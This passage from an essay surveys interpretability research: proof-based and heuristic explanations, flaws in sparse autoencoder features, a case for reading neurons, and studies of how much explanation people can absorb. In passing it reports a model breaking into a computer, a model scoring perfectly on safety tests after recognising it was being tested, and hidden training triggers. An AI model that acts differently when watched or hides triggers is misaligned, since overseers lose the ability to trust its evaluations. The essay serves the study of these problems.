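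Anthropic's team has given up completeness as its main aim, but most of its new work still depends on human understanding. In that respect, its change is smaller than DeepMind's. Investigating what a model was thinking when it broke into a computer means trying to understand the model, and a public account of the causes has to make sense to people.

### Theorists: shorter proofs from better understanding

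Theorists still aim to explain how a network works, but they judge the explanation by a calculation rather than by whether a person understands it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with very small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer and one attention head. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

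They first worked out the method by hand. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, 41 gets about 77% of the attention the two share. A number 10 larger than another gets over 200,000 times as much attention.

They then used this understanding to prove statements of the form "this model's accuracy is at least b". A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. The longest proof doesn't use the explanation and consists of running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

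A shorter proof uses the way the attention head combines numbers. The model is right on (12, 40, 7, 33) if it is right on every simpler input built from the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others, such as (12, 40, 12, 33) and (7, 40, 7, 33). That leaves roughly 64³ combinations to check instead of 64⁴. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations, such as attention that depends only on the size of a number, and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations miss.

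| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations to check it | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion | about 1.1 billion |
| Use the structure of the attention head | 95.3% | about 34 million | about 16,000 |
| Also approximate parts of the model | 70.2% | about 2 million | about 8,000 |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers that someone would still have to get by observing the model, even if everything the proof assumes about the model's structure is correct. A proof that tries every input explains nothing, so it leaves 64 unexplained dimensions per input, one for each output score. Across 102 ways of building a proof, shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained but gave weaker guarantees.

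It is better to judge a proof by how much accuracy it guarantees for a given length than by its shortness alone, since anyone can prove in one line that the accuracy is at least 0%. Gross and colleagues compared proofs that used the same approximation of attention and found that the guarantees tended to be higher for models that the approximation fitted better. The guarantee can therefore measure an explanation's fidelity without anyone having to judge whether the explanation sounds convincing.

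### Why proof may be too strict

A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which small errors can add up to a large one. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 5 points, and 100 unexplained parts of a network each add 0.1 to that lead or subtract 0.1 from it. If their signs are unrelated, they typically shift the lead by about 1 point. In the worst case, all 100 subtract, which cuts the lead by 10 points and reverses the answer. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their one-layer model. When they approximated several of its tables separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. A large language model has many more layers through which errors can build up.

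The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work, concluded that proofs are unrealistic for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations, which give a best estimate on the assumption that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but that is the natural estimate if the digits follow no relevant pattern. In the example with 100 parts, a heuristic explanation would put the chance of a reversed answer at less than one in a million. For the model that picks the largest number, ARC's heuristic explanation estimated the accuracy much more closely than the proofs did.

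ARC grades such explanations by their total surprise in bits, which is the number of coincidences in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains given the explanation. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which looks random but always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, the TRUE output for each of the 256 possible input combinations is a 1-bit surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

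A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. This takes 1 bit to specify, because the gate could have been an AND, and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits of surprise, for a total of about 107. A full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half, so the last gate computes "X or not X". This takes 1 bit for the last gate, 15 for the matching pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the matching pattern of AND and OR gates. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 bits.

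Like description length, this measure adds a penalty for the explanation itself to a penalty for what it fails to explain. ARC doesn't require the explanation to be readable. If a network has memorised a million facts with no pattern among them, a table of a million entries is a good enough explanation. A ranked list of a million features could in principle be good enough too, if it accounted for the behaviour with a low enough total penalty.

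ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that with an exact definition and an automatic check, finding explanations becomes a search that a computer can carry out. ARC hopes to use these explanations to verify that a network won't behave dangerously in situations nobody has tested. This is mostly a plan so far, and in *Returning to ARC* the Center's executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet".

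Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation can be overturned if someone finds a connection it missed. For example, if training had made all 100 parts point the same way in response to a rare phrase, the estimate of one in a million would be badly wrong for inputs containing that phrase. ARC expects to build explanations during training, partly to catch such hidden triggers, but it has not shown that this works for a large network.

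### What a test of use can miss

A task can test only for problems that somebody thought to check. Accuracy tests could not expose the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have known at once that something was wrong. Similarly, the bank can measure whether its network uses postcodes if it already suspects this, but a person who understands the network might notice a problem that nobody had suspected.

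A good score can also be misleading. In DeepMind's experiment with harmful requests, the harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, which differed in formatting details such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets. Smith and colleagues noticed this because their sparse-autoencoder probes had readable features, and they removed the differences before making the comparison, which the sparse-autoencoder probes lost. They think they could have found the problem without those probes, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler tools. But both alternatives still involve a person looking for the reason behind a score. Sonnet 4.5's perfect result on Anthropic's safety tests is a more worrying example, because the model had recognised that it was being tested.

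Nanda and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now". They also count some tests of understanding as tasks, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have planted in a model. This is a good reply, although such a test only covers goals that someone has already thought of. They want part of the field to continue open-ended research for discoveries that nobody can specify in advance. They advise most researchers, however, to set a time limit on it and then show that what they found is useful for something.

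The problem is harder for theorists, because a computer can check only exact statements. "The output is the largest of the four numbers" is exact, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what makes a loan decision fair. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations because criteria like fairness lack such a statement.

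## Are the million features the model's own parts?

Reading a model's features can reveal an unsuspected problem only if the model really uses those features. Researchers choose the number of features before they train a sparse autoencoder, so their choice is part of the reason there are a million features. If another tool would divide the same activations into a thousand parts, some of the problem of too many features comes from the tool.

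In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of parts canonical if it is the only correct set, leaves nothing out, and contains no part that divides into smaller ones. Some researchers expected a long enough list of features to meet this standard.

### Splitting and absorption

The first sign of trouble was feature splitting, in which a longer list replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Leask and colleagues recount that a short list for one small model had a single feature for base64, a code that writes computer files as plain letters and digits. A longer list had three features, one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

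*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a similar split in features that detect a word's first letter. In a list of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, one feature detects a lowercase "l" and another an uppercase "L". This does little harm, because anyone can recognise the two pieces and recombine them.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another of the Gemma lists, one feature seems to detect words that begin with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction points only about a fifth as strongly towards "starts with S", but the feature is about five times as active, so it supplies roughly the same signal. Deleting the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. Deleting everything in it except the "starts with S" component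 had no significant effect, so the weakening came from the loss of that component.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the problem with invented data built from four known features pointing in perpendicular directions. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, a sparse autoencoder with four slots recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 was made active only alongside feature 0, the slot for feature 0 was inactive whenever feature 1 was active, and the slot for feature 1 represented both. The approximation can be perfect with or without this absorption. But training penalises active slots, so it favours absorption, which lowers their average number from 0.40 to 0.35.

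In a loan network, a "late payments" feature might not activate on late mortgage payments because a narrower feature covers them. Someone checking only the general feature would conclude that late payments played no part in refusing an applicant who had missed her mortgage payments. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in longer lists of features and in lists with fewer features active. They measured it only for first-letter features, and their method doesn't work in a model's last layers, but the toy example suggests it can happen wherever one feature implies another.

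### No list size is final

Leask and colleagues tested whether longer lists converge on a complete set. They trained eight lists for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from longer lists into shorter ones. A feature that reduces the error when added carries information that the shorter list lacked, while one that increases the error mostly duplicates what the list already had.

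Of the 1,536 features in one list, 657 have no close match in the list of 768. One of these is a feature for "make sure". When it is active, the error rises by 0.59 with the shorter list and by 0.29 with the longer one. The error fell with every doubling of the list's length, from 2.72 for the shortest list to 1.14 for the longest, and the last doubling still cut it by 6%. So all the shorter lists were incomplete, and there is no evidence that the longest is complete.

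Longer lists also contain features for combinations of properties. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active at a time, so the penalty on active features favours the nine. This could account for some very long lists, because six properties with ten possible values each need only 60 features but have a million combinations.

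Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in GPT-2 by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein became a mixture of entries for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of a feature's entries picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

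However, the ingredients account for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Some of the rest may be specific to Einstein, in which case the feature is more than a combination of ingredients. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models, and their lists were all shorter than Anthropic's. They still provide strong evidence against treating the length of any list as a fact about the model, and they recommend trying several lengths and using whichever suits the task.

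### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether readable features show that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. They scored each description by how accurately the language model could use it alone to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones where the feature was active.

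For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores. Scores fell almost to chance only in a separate control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random code every time it appeared. The trained and random scores probably overlap because text has structure of its own. A rare word produces distinctive activations even in an untrained network, and a sparse autoencoder can detect them.

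Most features in the random networks responded to one token or a few, whereas features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. So a high readability score is poor evidence that the model learned a feature, but features in trained models aren't necessarily spurious.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* finds the same weakness in many other methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found signals that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten of every 200 tests on pure noise will give a positive result. The paper runs a similar analysis on a language model with random weights reading 300 sentences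 from film reviews, and finds activations that seem to track whether a review is positive.

A standard correction solves that problem, but it doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well. For example, the bank refuses anyone with high debt or late payments. If an applicant has both, removing either one alone changes nothing, so one researcher might report that neither matters. A second might keep only the debt, see that the bank still refuses, and report that debt is the cause. A third might do the same with the late payments. All three researchers' experiments are accurate. Removing both problems at once would reveal the rule, but a large network has far too many combinations to test them all.

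The paper recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network, which takes little extra work. It also argues that a network has no single correct explanation. If so, the question of whether features are the model's own parts is badly posed, and researchers should ask what a given list of features helps them predict or change. This is sensible where a network has several redundant ways to reach an answer, but nobody knows how much of a language model works that way.

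### Cammarata's case for neurons

Nick Cammarata argues in an October 2026 essay for Goodfire that researchers were wrong to give up on neurons. They gave up on them because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition seemed to explain why. Cammarata helped establish that view and now thinks it was wrong.

The essay begins with InceptionV1, an early image network with a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now believes the neuron detects a V shape they share, according to a news report on newsroomamerica.com (2026). Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He blames the original difficulty on faults in the architecture, made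 worse by weak interpretability tools, rather than on a shortage of neurons.

In language models, he followed neurons through training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things. He calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining neurons that look like mixtures.

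In recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata examines each side, or pole, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

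Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally. The figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before one ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tools also make mistakes, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Another reason for caution is that people can usually find something in common between two inputs once they have seen them, so a description is more convincing if it predicts new cases.

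Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. Using only written descriptions of neurons, a language model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to a given neuron's subject. In a harder test, they deleted a neuron's strong activations and substituted values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired. They also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These are good results, though the researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

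Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar conclusion by examining what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment. This measurement would not detect a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts at different moments.

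### Replies to Cammarata

Other researchers are divided. The same news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda, who finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the outlook for interpretability. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

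testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and other unusual texts. This is a fair request, since a description that holds only for ordinary text could fail exactly where a model behaves dangerously.

Tigges and colleagues also found that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of their model's neuron activations for each token raised its error by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 other open models can do without for the same increase in error. The share that had to be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose about twentyfold. This supports Sarkar's worry that larger models take more explaining.

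Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a compromise in which superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream is the shared set of activations that each layer of a language model adds its results to and later layers read from. Linsefors expects superposition there because many features have to share limited space, but thinks it would cause too much interference in the neurons. If that is right, neurons could be readable, while the residual stream, where researchers train many of their sparse autoencoders, would still need a tool to separate its features.

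Readable neurons would not shorten the list much, either. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. Reading one label every five seconds would take more than two years of full-time work, and the 2–4% that nobody understands would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. The advantage of neurons is that their number doesn't depend on the interpretability tool.

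How finely features are split depends on the model's size, which its designers choose. Cammarata found that a small image network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger version has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is feature splitting inside the model itself. Cars can be grouped finely or coarsely, so some splitting would probably appear whatever tool researchers used.

### Evidence that features are real

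The best evidence for features is that changing them can change a model's behaviour as predicted. In an Anthropic update from May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) compared two features that both seemed to represent "green". When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mostly influenced later features concerned with the numerical codes that web pages use for colours, so the researchers expected it to matter for a question about those codes. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

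The same experiment shows that a label can be a poor guide to a feature's effect. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change the answer to a prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it influences improved the score to 0.355, still far from reliable.

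An effect on behaviour also doesn't prove that a feature is a single part. Suppressing the "Einstein" feature would probably change what GPT-2 writes about Einstein even if the model builds the concept out of separate parts for science, fame and German.

Another argument is that similar features turn up in different models. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found that the features of separately trained small models were mostly similar, and resembled each other more than they resembled either model's neurons. But Heap and colleagues' experiment suggests that models trained on the same kind of text could share features that come from the text. The list of features can also vary for a single model. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two lists of about 131,000 features for the same part of Llama 3 8B, produced by training from different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their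 features.

### Nested lists

Absorption, at least, may be fixable. In 2025, Bussmann and others introduced Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, whose feature lists are nested like Russian dolls. The full list contains a shorter list, which contains a shorter one still, and training requires each to approximate the activations by itself. The shortest list has to cover as much as possible with few features, so its features tend to be general, and the longer lists add detail.

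Chanin and colleagues' four invented features show why this discourages absorption. Suppose the short list has room only for feature 0. When feature 1 is active, the short list's squared error is 1 if feature 0's slot is also active, and 2 if it isn't, because the list then misses both features. These inputs make up 5% of the total, so leaving the slot inactive adds 0.05 to the average error. It reduces the average penalty by only 0.05 × λ, where λ is the penalty for each active feature, so absorption lowers the sum of error and penalty only if λ is greater than 1. With a penalty that high, leaving feature 0 out would give a lower sum than representing it at all.

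Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption in real models, but a slightly worse approximation. Nesting can also cause a different distortion. The specific feature 1 is active on a fifth of the inputs where the general feature 0 is, so the short list gives the best approximation when its single direction, which should represent only feature 0, also includes about a fifth of feature 1.

Researchers still choose the number and length of the lists, so nesting doesn't produce a canonical set of features. But the choice matters less, because a reader who stops at the short list has a rough account of the activations, rather than an arbitrary selection from a long list.

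### What would settle the question

The same penalty shaped all the lists, so agreement between lists of different lengths is weak evidence that the parts are real. Agreement between methods that start from different things would be much stronger evidence. Sparse autoencoders start from activations, parameter decomposition from weights, and Cammarata's approach from neurons. There is a small hint of agreement so far. Parameter decomposition found about the same number of parts however many the researchers allowed, and Linsefors points out that it found fewer parts than neurons in the layers it decomposed, although superposition would lead us to expect more.

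Researchers would first have to try the methods on networks whose mechanism they already know, because they either built it in or worked it out completely, as Gross and colleagues did for the network that picks the largest of four numbers. The test networks should include redundant pathways, like the bank's two reasons for refusal, and general features that contain specific ones, where ordinary sparse autoencoders failed. Researchers should also run each method on a copy of the network with random weights, where it should not find the mechanism.

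If the methods recovered the known parts and then all divided a language model in the same way, the number of parts would be a fact about that model. If they recovered the known parts but divided the language model differently, there might be more than one correct way to divide it, and people could reasonably choose the division that gives the shortest answer to their question.

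## How much explanation can a person take in?

Even the shortest accurate explanation may be too long for its reader to take in. Designers of explanations often borrow a limit of seven or four items from psychology, but those numbers come from experiments on memory and don't measure how long an explanation can be. In experiments where people use explanations, length matters, but so do the reader's task and familiarity with the terms.

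### Seven items or four chunks

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, the psychologist George Miller (1956) noted that people can repeat about seven items after hearing a list once, but he suspected that the sevens found in different experiments were a coincidence. In one experiment he describes, people could repeat about nine binary digits, or about five words from a set of 1,000. A binary digit carries one bit of information and each word about ten, so the five words held more than five times as much information as the nine digits. George Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of chunks, which are units the person already knows.

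People can therefore remember more by learning larger chunks. A beginner at telegraphy hears separate dots and dashes, and later hears letters, words and whole phrases. Another psychologist, Sidney Smith, drilled himself in renaming groups of binary digits, such as 101 as "5", until he could repeat about 40 digits in a row. People who had studied the same schemes for only five or ten minutes improved less than expected, because they lost part of the next group while translating the last one.

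In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan reviewed later evidence and put the real limit at three to five chunks. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair. The limit varies with the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can hold about eight digits or six words, but only one or two shaded cubes.

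A bank can't work out from this how long its letters can be, partly because experts form larger chunks. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), the participant went from repeating 7 digits to repeating 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. Chase and Ericsson propose that skilled people can quickly retrieve what they need from long-term memory, which in effect expands their working memory within their own field. A loan officer may take in a whole credit history as one familiar type of case, while the applicant has to consider each entry separately.

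The other reason is that people can write things down. Someone reading an explanation can look back at it, unlike a participant in a memory experiment, who has to recall a list after it is taken away. Working memory limits how many parts a reader can combine in one step, but a long explanation can consist of many small steps.

Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, nevertheless start from seven plus or minus two and propose a score for explainability:

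E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I).

Here Nᵢ is the number of chunks in the model's input, Nₒ is the number in the explanation, and I is how strongly they interact, from 0 to 1. Each weight w is a third by default. Islam and colleagues did not test the score on people, and it can give strange results. Three features that interact as strongly as possible score 0.22, while a million features that don't interact at all score 0.33, so the million would count as easier to explain.

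Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but find that the existing formulas for it all measure some form of size. The entropy of a ranking doesn't measure effort either. Measuring effort requires watching people work with explanations.

### Longer rules and new concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online to use sets of rules that recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. For example, a rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong. The researchers excluded people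 who failed the practice questions and a few who took more than five minutes on one question, which left 367.

The researchers varied the number of lines from two to ten, the number of new concepts from one to five, and the number of times each condition appeared from two to five. A new concept was a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules. The table shows how much each addition increased response time among people who answered correctly.

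| Addition to the rules | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect for both food and medicine. Extra lines and longer recommendations each had a significant effect for only one of the two, and repetition had no significant effect for either. New concepts therefore seem to be the most demanding addition, but the design exaggerates the difference, because participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply.

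People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when each new concept had a name and a separate definition than when it was written out within the rules. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, and suspect that the definitions made the rules harder to scan. Sidney Smith's experiment suggests another explanation, that a name saves effort only after the reader has learned it. Readers already know the word "Texas" when researchers use it to label a group of a language model's features, but they have to learn a name invented for an unfamiliar feature.

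None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The rules stayed on the screen and the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably coped with harder rules by taking longer. Someone with less time might make more mistakes. The researchers also tested no explanation longer than ten lines plus some definitions.

The task affected response time more than the length of the explanation did. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to predict a recommendation, while going from two lines to ten added only about 8 or 9 seconds. They also made more mistakes when judging changes. A refused loan applicant has to answer this kind of question when she wonders what she could do to get the loan.

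### Seeing a model's weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when it is simple and they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded price for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

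In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights. This supports Lipton's point that a linear model is not automatically easy to follow.

People did not follow a model more closely when they could see its two weights than when it used eight features and its workings were hidden. Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model's estimates were more accurate than the estimates people made after seeing them.

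The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's weights corrected an inflated price less than people who couldn't. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and didn't use the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the bathrooms added $1.05 million to the estimate and the floor area added $726,000. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

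Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment, and that working out the model's answer first had anchored them to a high price. When another 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, visible weights no longer made their estimates significantly worse. In the last experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again led to worse estimates among people who didn't see the warning. Estimates were better among those who did, and showing them the weights made no significant difference.

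That last experiment used only the two-feature model, so two weights were enough to cause the problem. Two weights fit easily within working memory, which means even a short explanation can draw attention away from what matters.

Although the visible weights hindered participants who were estimating prices, they helped the researchers find a flaw in the model. The researchers saw from the weights that the model gave bathrooms too much weight, and they used this to design the odd apartments. They point out that this would have been harder with a hidden model. All the participants were members of the public using one simple model, so loan officers or engineers might do better.

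### When more explanation helps

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) reports some evidence in favour of longer explanations. The researchers gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight song recommendations, with explanations on paper. The system found 15 listeners with similar tastes among 200,000, took other artists they liked, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs.

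The explanations varied in soundness (how truthful each part was) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). To reduce soundness, the researchers explained a simpler surrogate instead of the 100 trees. To reduce completeness, they showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out information such as a flow chart of the whole process. They scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones.

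Three of the four highest scores came from people with the soundest and most complete explanation. The researchers had expected a medium version to work best, but most people who got it scored among the lowest. A sound but incomplete explanation also led to poor scores, and one person who received it said she couldn't make much sense of it. People found a complete but heavily simplified explanation most worth the effort, but they trusted it least. One participant couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing as the reason for a song.

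The result is a good reason to doubt that shorter explanations are always better, and it qualifies Sarkar's argument that there is a limit to how much an explanation can contain. It is weak evidence for any particular length, because each group had only four or five people. Even the fullest explanation showed just four of the 100 trees for each song. It may have worked well because it covered every stage of the process without listing every part. An explanation of a language model might similarly teach people more with a sentence on each stage than with a page on one stage.

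### Feeling that one understands

Everyone in Kulesza and colleagues' study had a complete list of the system's inputs, but at some point they all assumed it used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One person had read the list several times before asking whether the system used the lyrics. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, also warn that people draw false conclusions about things an explanation never mentions, and propose pairing explanations so that each covers what the other leaves out. Even if a bank's letter states what it leaves out, applicants may still make their own assumptions about the omissions.

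Leaving things out could even make an explanation feel more complete. *How people detect incomplete explanations* proposes that people consider an explanation complete if it lets them form a single mental picture of what happened, and incomplete if they have to consider several. Suppose one letter says that the bank refused an applicant because of her late payments, and another says that her debt also contributed. The second letter tells her more, but she may wonder whether fixing one problem would be enough. The first letter doesn't raise that question, so it may feel more complete.

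Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to think they understand something more deeply than they do. The illusion could arise with long explanations as well as short ones. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), 32 people read short or detailed descriptions of the data used to train AI systems. The detailed descriptions took more effort, but people preferred them, trusted the systems more and felt they understood them better.

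It is less clear whether participants actually understood the systems better. The researchers asked them to name each system's advantages and disadvantages, then graded the answers. In a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) concede that this measure is limited, because people can reach different but defensible conclusions from the same information. They also noticed that participants read some parts of the detailed descriptions and overlooked others. They warn that participants may have felt they understood more than they did, although the study doesn't prove this.

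A bank that asked applicants whether they understood its letters would have the same problem, because it would learn only how confident they felt. It would learn much more by asking them what would happen if they paid off half their debt. Few researchers have tested understanding this way. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review, found that few studies looked directly at how users thought a system worked, and that those few relied on self-reports or interviews.

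### Few tests with readers of language models

There is little evidence on how well people can use explanations of language models, particularly lists of features and attribution graphs. *Beware the Rationalization Trap* cites studies from 2020 and 2021 to argue that explanations of language models had done little to improve users' understanding. Those studies predate today's long lists of features, so they don't show whether newer methods do better.

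Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% of the papers concerned concept-based explanations, a category that includes sparse autoencoders. Only 11% of all 617 papers included a user study. The model's classifications matched human answers in 88% of a small sample, so these figures are approximate. The survey leaves out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

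Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who use these methods, and 44% said they had difficulty explaining results to end users. The same share didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

Existing tests of features mostly don't measure how much explanation a person can take in. In one kind of test, a language model uses a neuron's description to predict when the neuron is active. Accurate predictions show that the description contains information, but not that a person could combine a thousand such descriptions. Lindsey and colleagues estimate from their own experience that a trained person needs one or two hours to understand an attribution graph, but they didn't test what that person could then predict about the model.

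### Explanations in layers

A layered explanation starts with a short summary and gives more detail when the reader asks for it, so the whole can be very large while each view stays small. Interface designers call this progressive disclosure. Nielsen, in *Progressive Disclosure*, says that four decades of evidence support it, because beginners learn faster and make fewer errors while experts need only an extra click. Most of that evidence comes from software features and settings, where people usually know what they want to do, but someone reading about a model may not know what to look for.

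If features are sorted into a hierarchy in which every group splits into four, ten levels are enough for 4¹⁰ features, or just over a million. Someone going from the top to one feature reads four labels at each level, or 40 in total, which takes about three minutes at five seconds each. Reading the whole list of features at the same pace would take 35 working weeks.

Smaller views need more levels, however, and the reader can choose the wrong group at each one. If she chooses correctly 95% of the time, she gets through ten levels without a mistake only about 60% of the time. With 100 groups in each view, she needs only three levels, and at the same success rate per level she would reach the right feature 86% of the time. But she would have to read 300 labels, which takes 25 minutes, and choosing from 100 groups is probably harder than choosing from four. The best size for a view is therefore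 not obvious, and working memory does not imply that it should be four.

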